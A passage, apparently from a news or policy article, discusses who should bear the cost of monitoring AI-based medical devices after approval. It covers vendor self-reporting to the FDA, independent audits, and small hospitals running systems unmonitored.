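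Makers could pay for the monitoring instead, through fees or as a condition of authorisation. Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working, though in her experience this is "not always happening". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who commented on the FDA paper, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies' own updates about their devices. That would cost regulators little, but a company that reports a decline in its product's performance loses sales. The reports would be more credible if an independent laboratory or the hospitals audited a sample of the data.

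If nobody assigns the cost of monitoring, patients and frontline staff bear it. A small hospital with no budget for monitoring can decline to buy the system, in which case its patients lose any benefit, or it can use the system unmonitored. Unmonitored use is cheaper, and until something goes wrong, a regulator can't tell the system from one that works. The Commission's proposal to write these duties into contracts would at least make hospitals discuss the cost before they buy. But if a hospital can't afford to carry out its duties under the contract, the contract protects the maker more than the patients.
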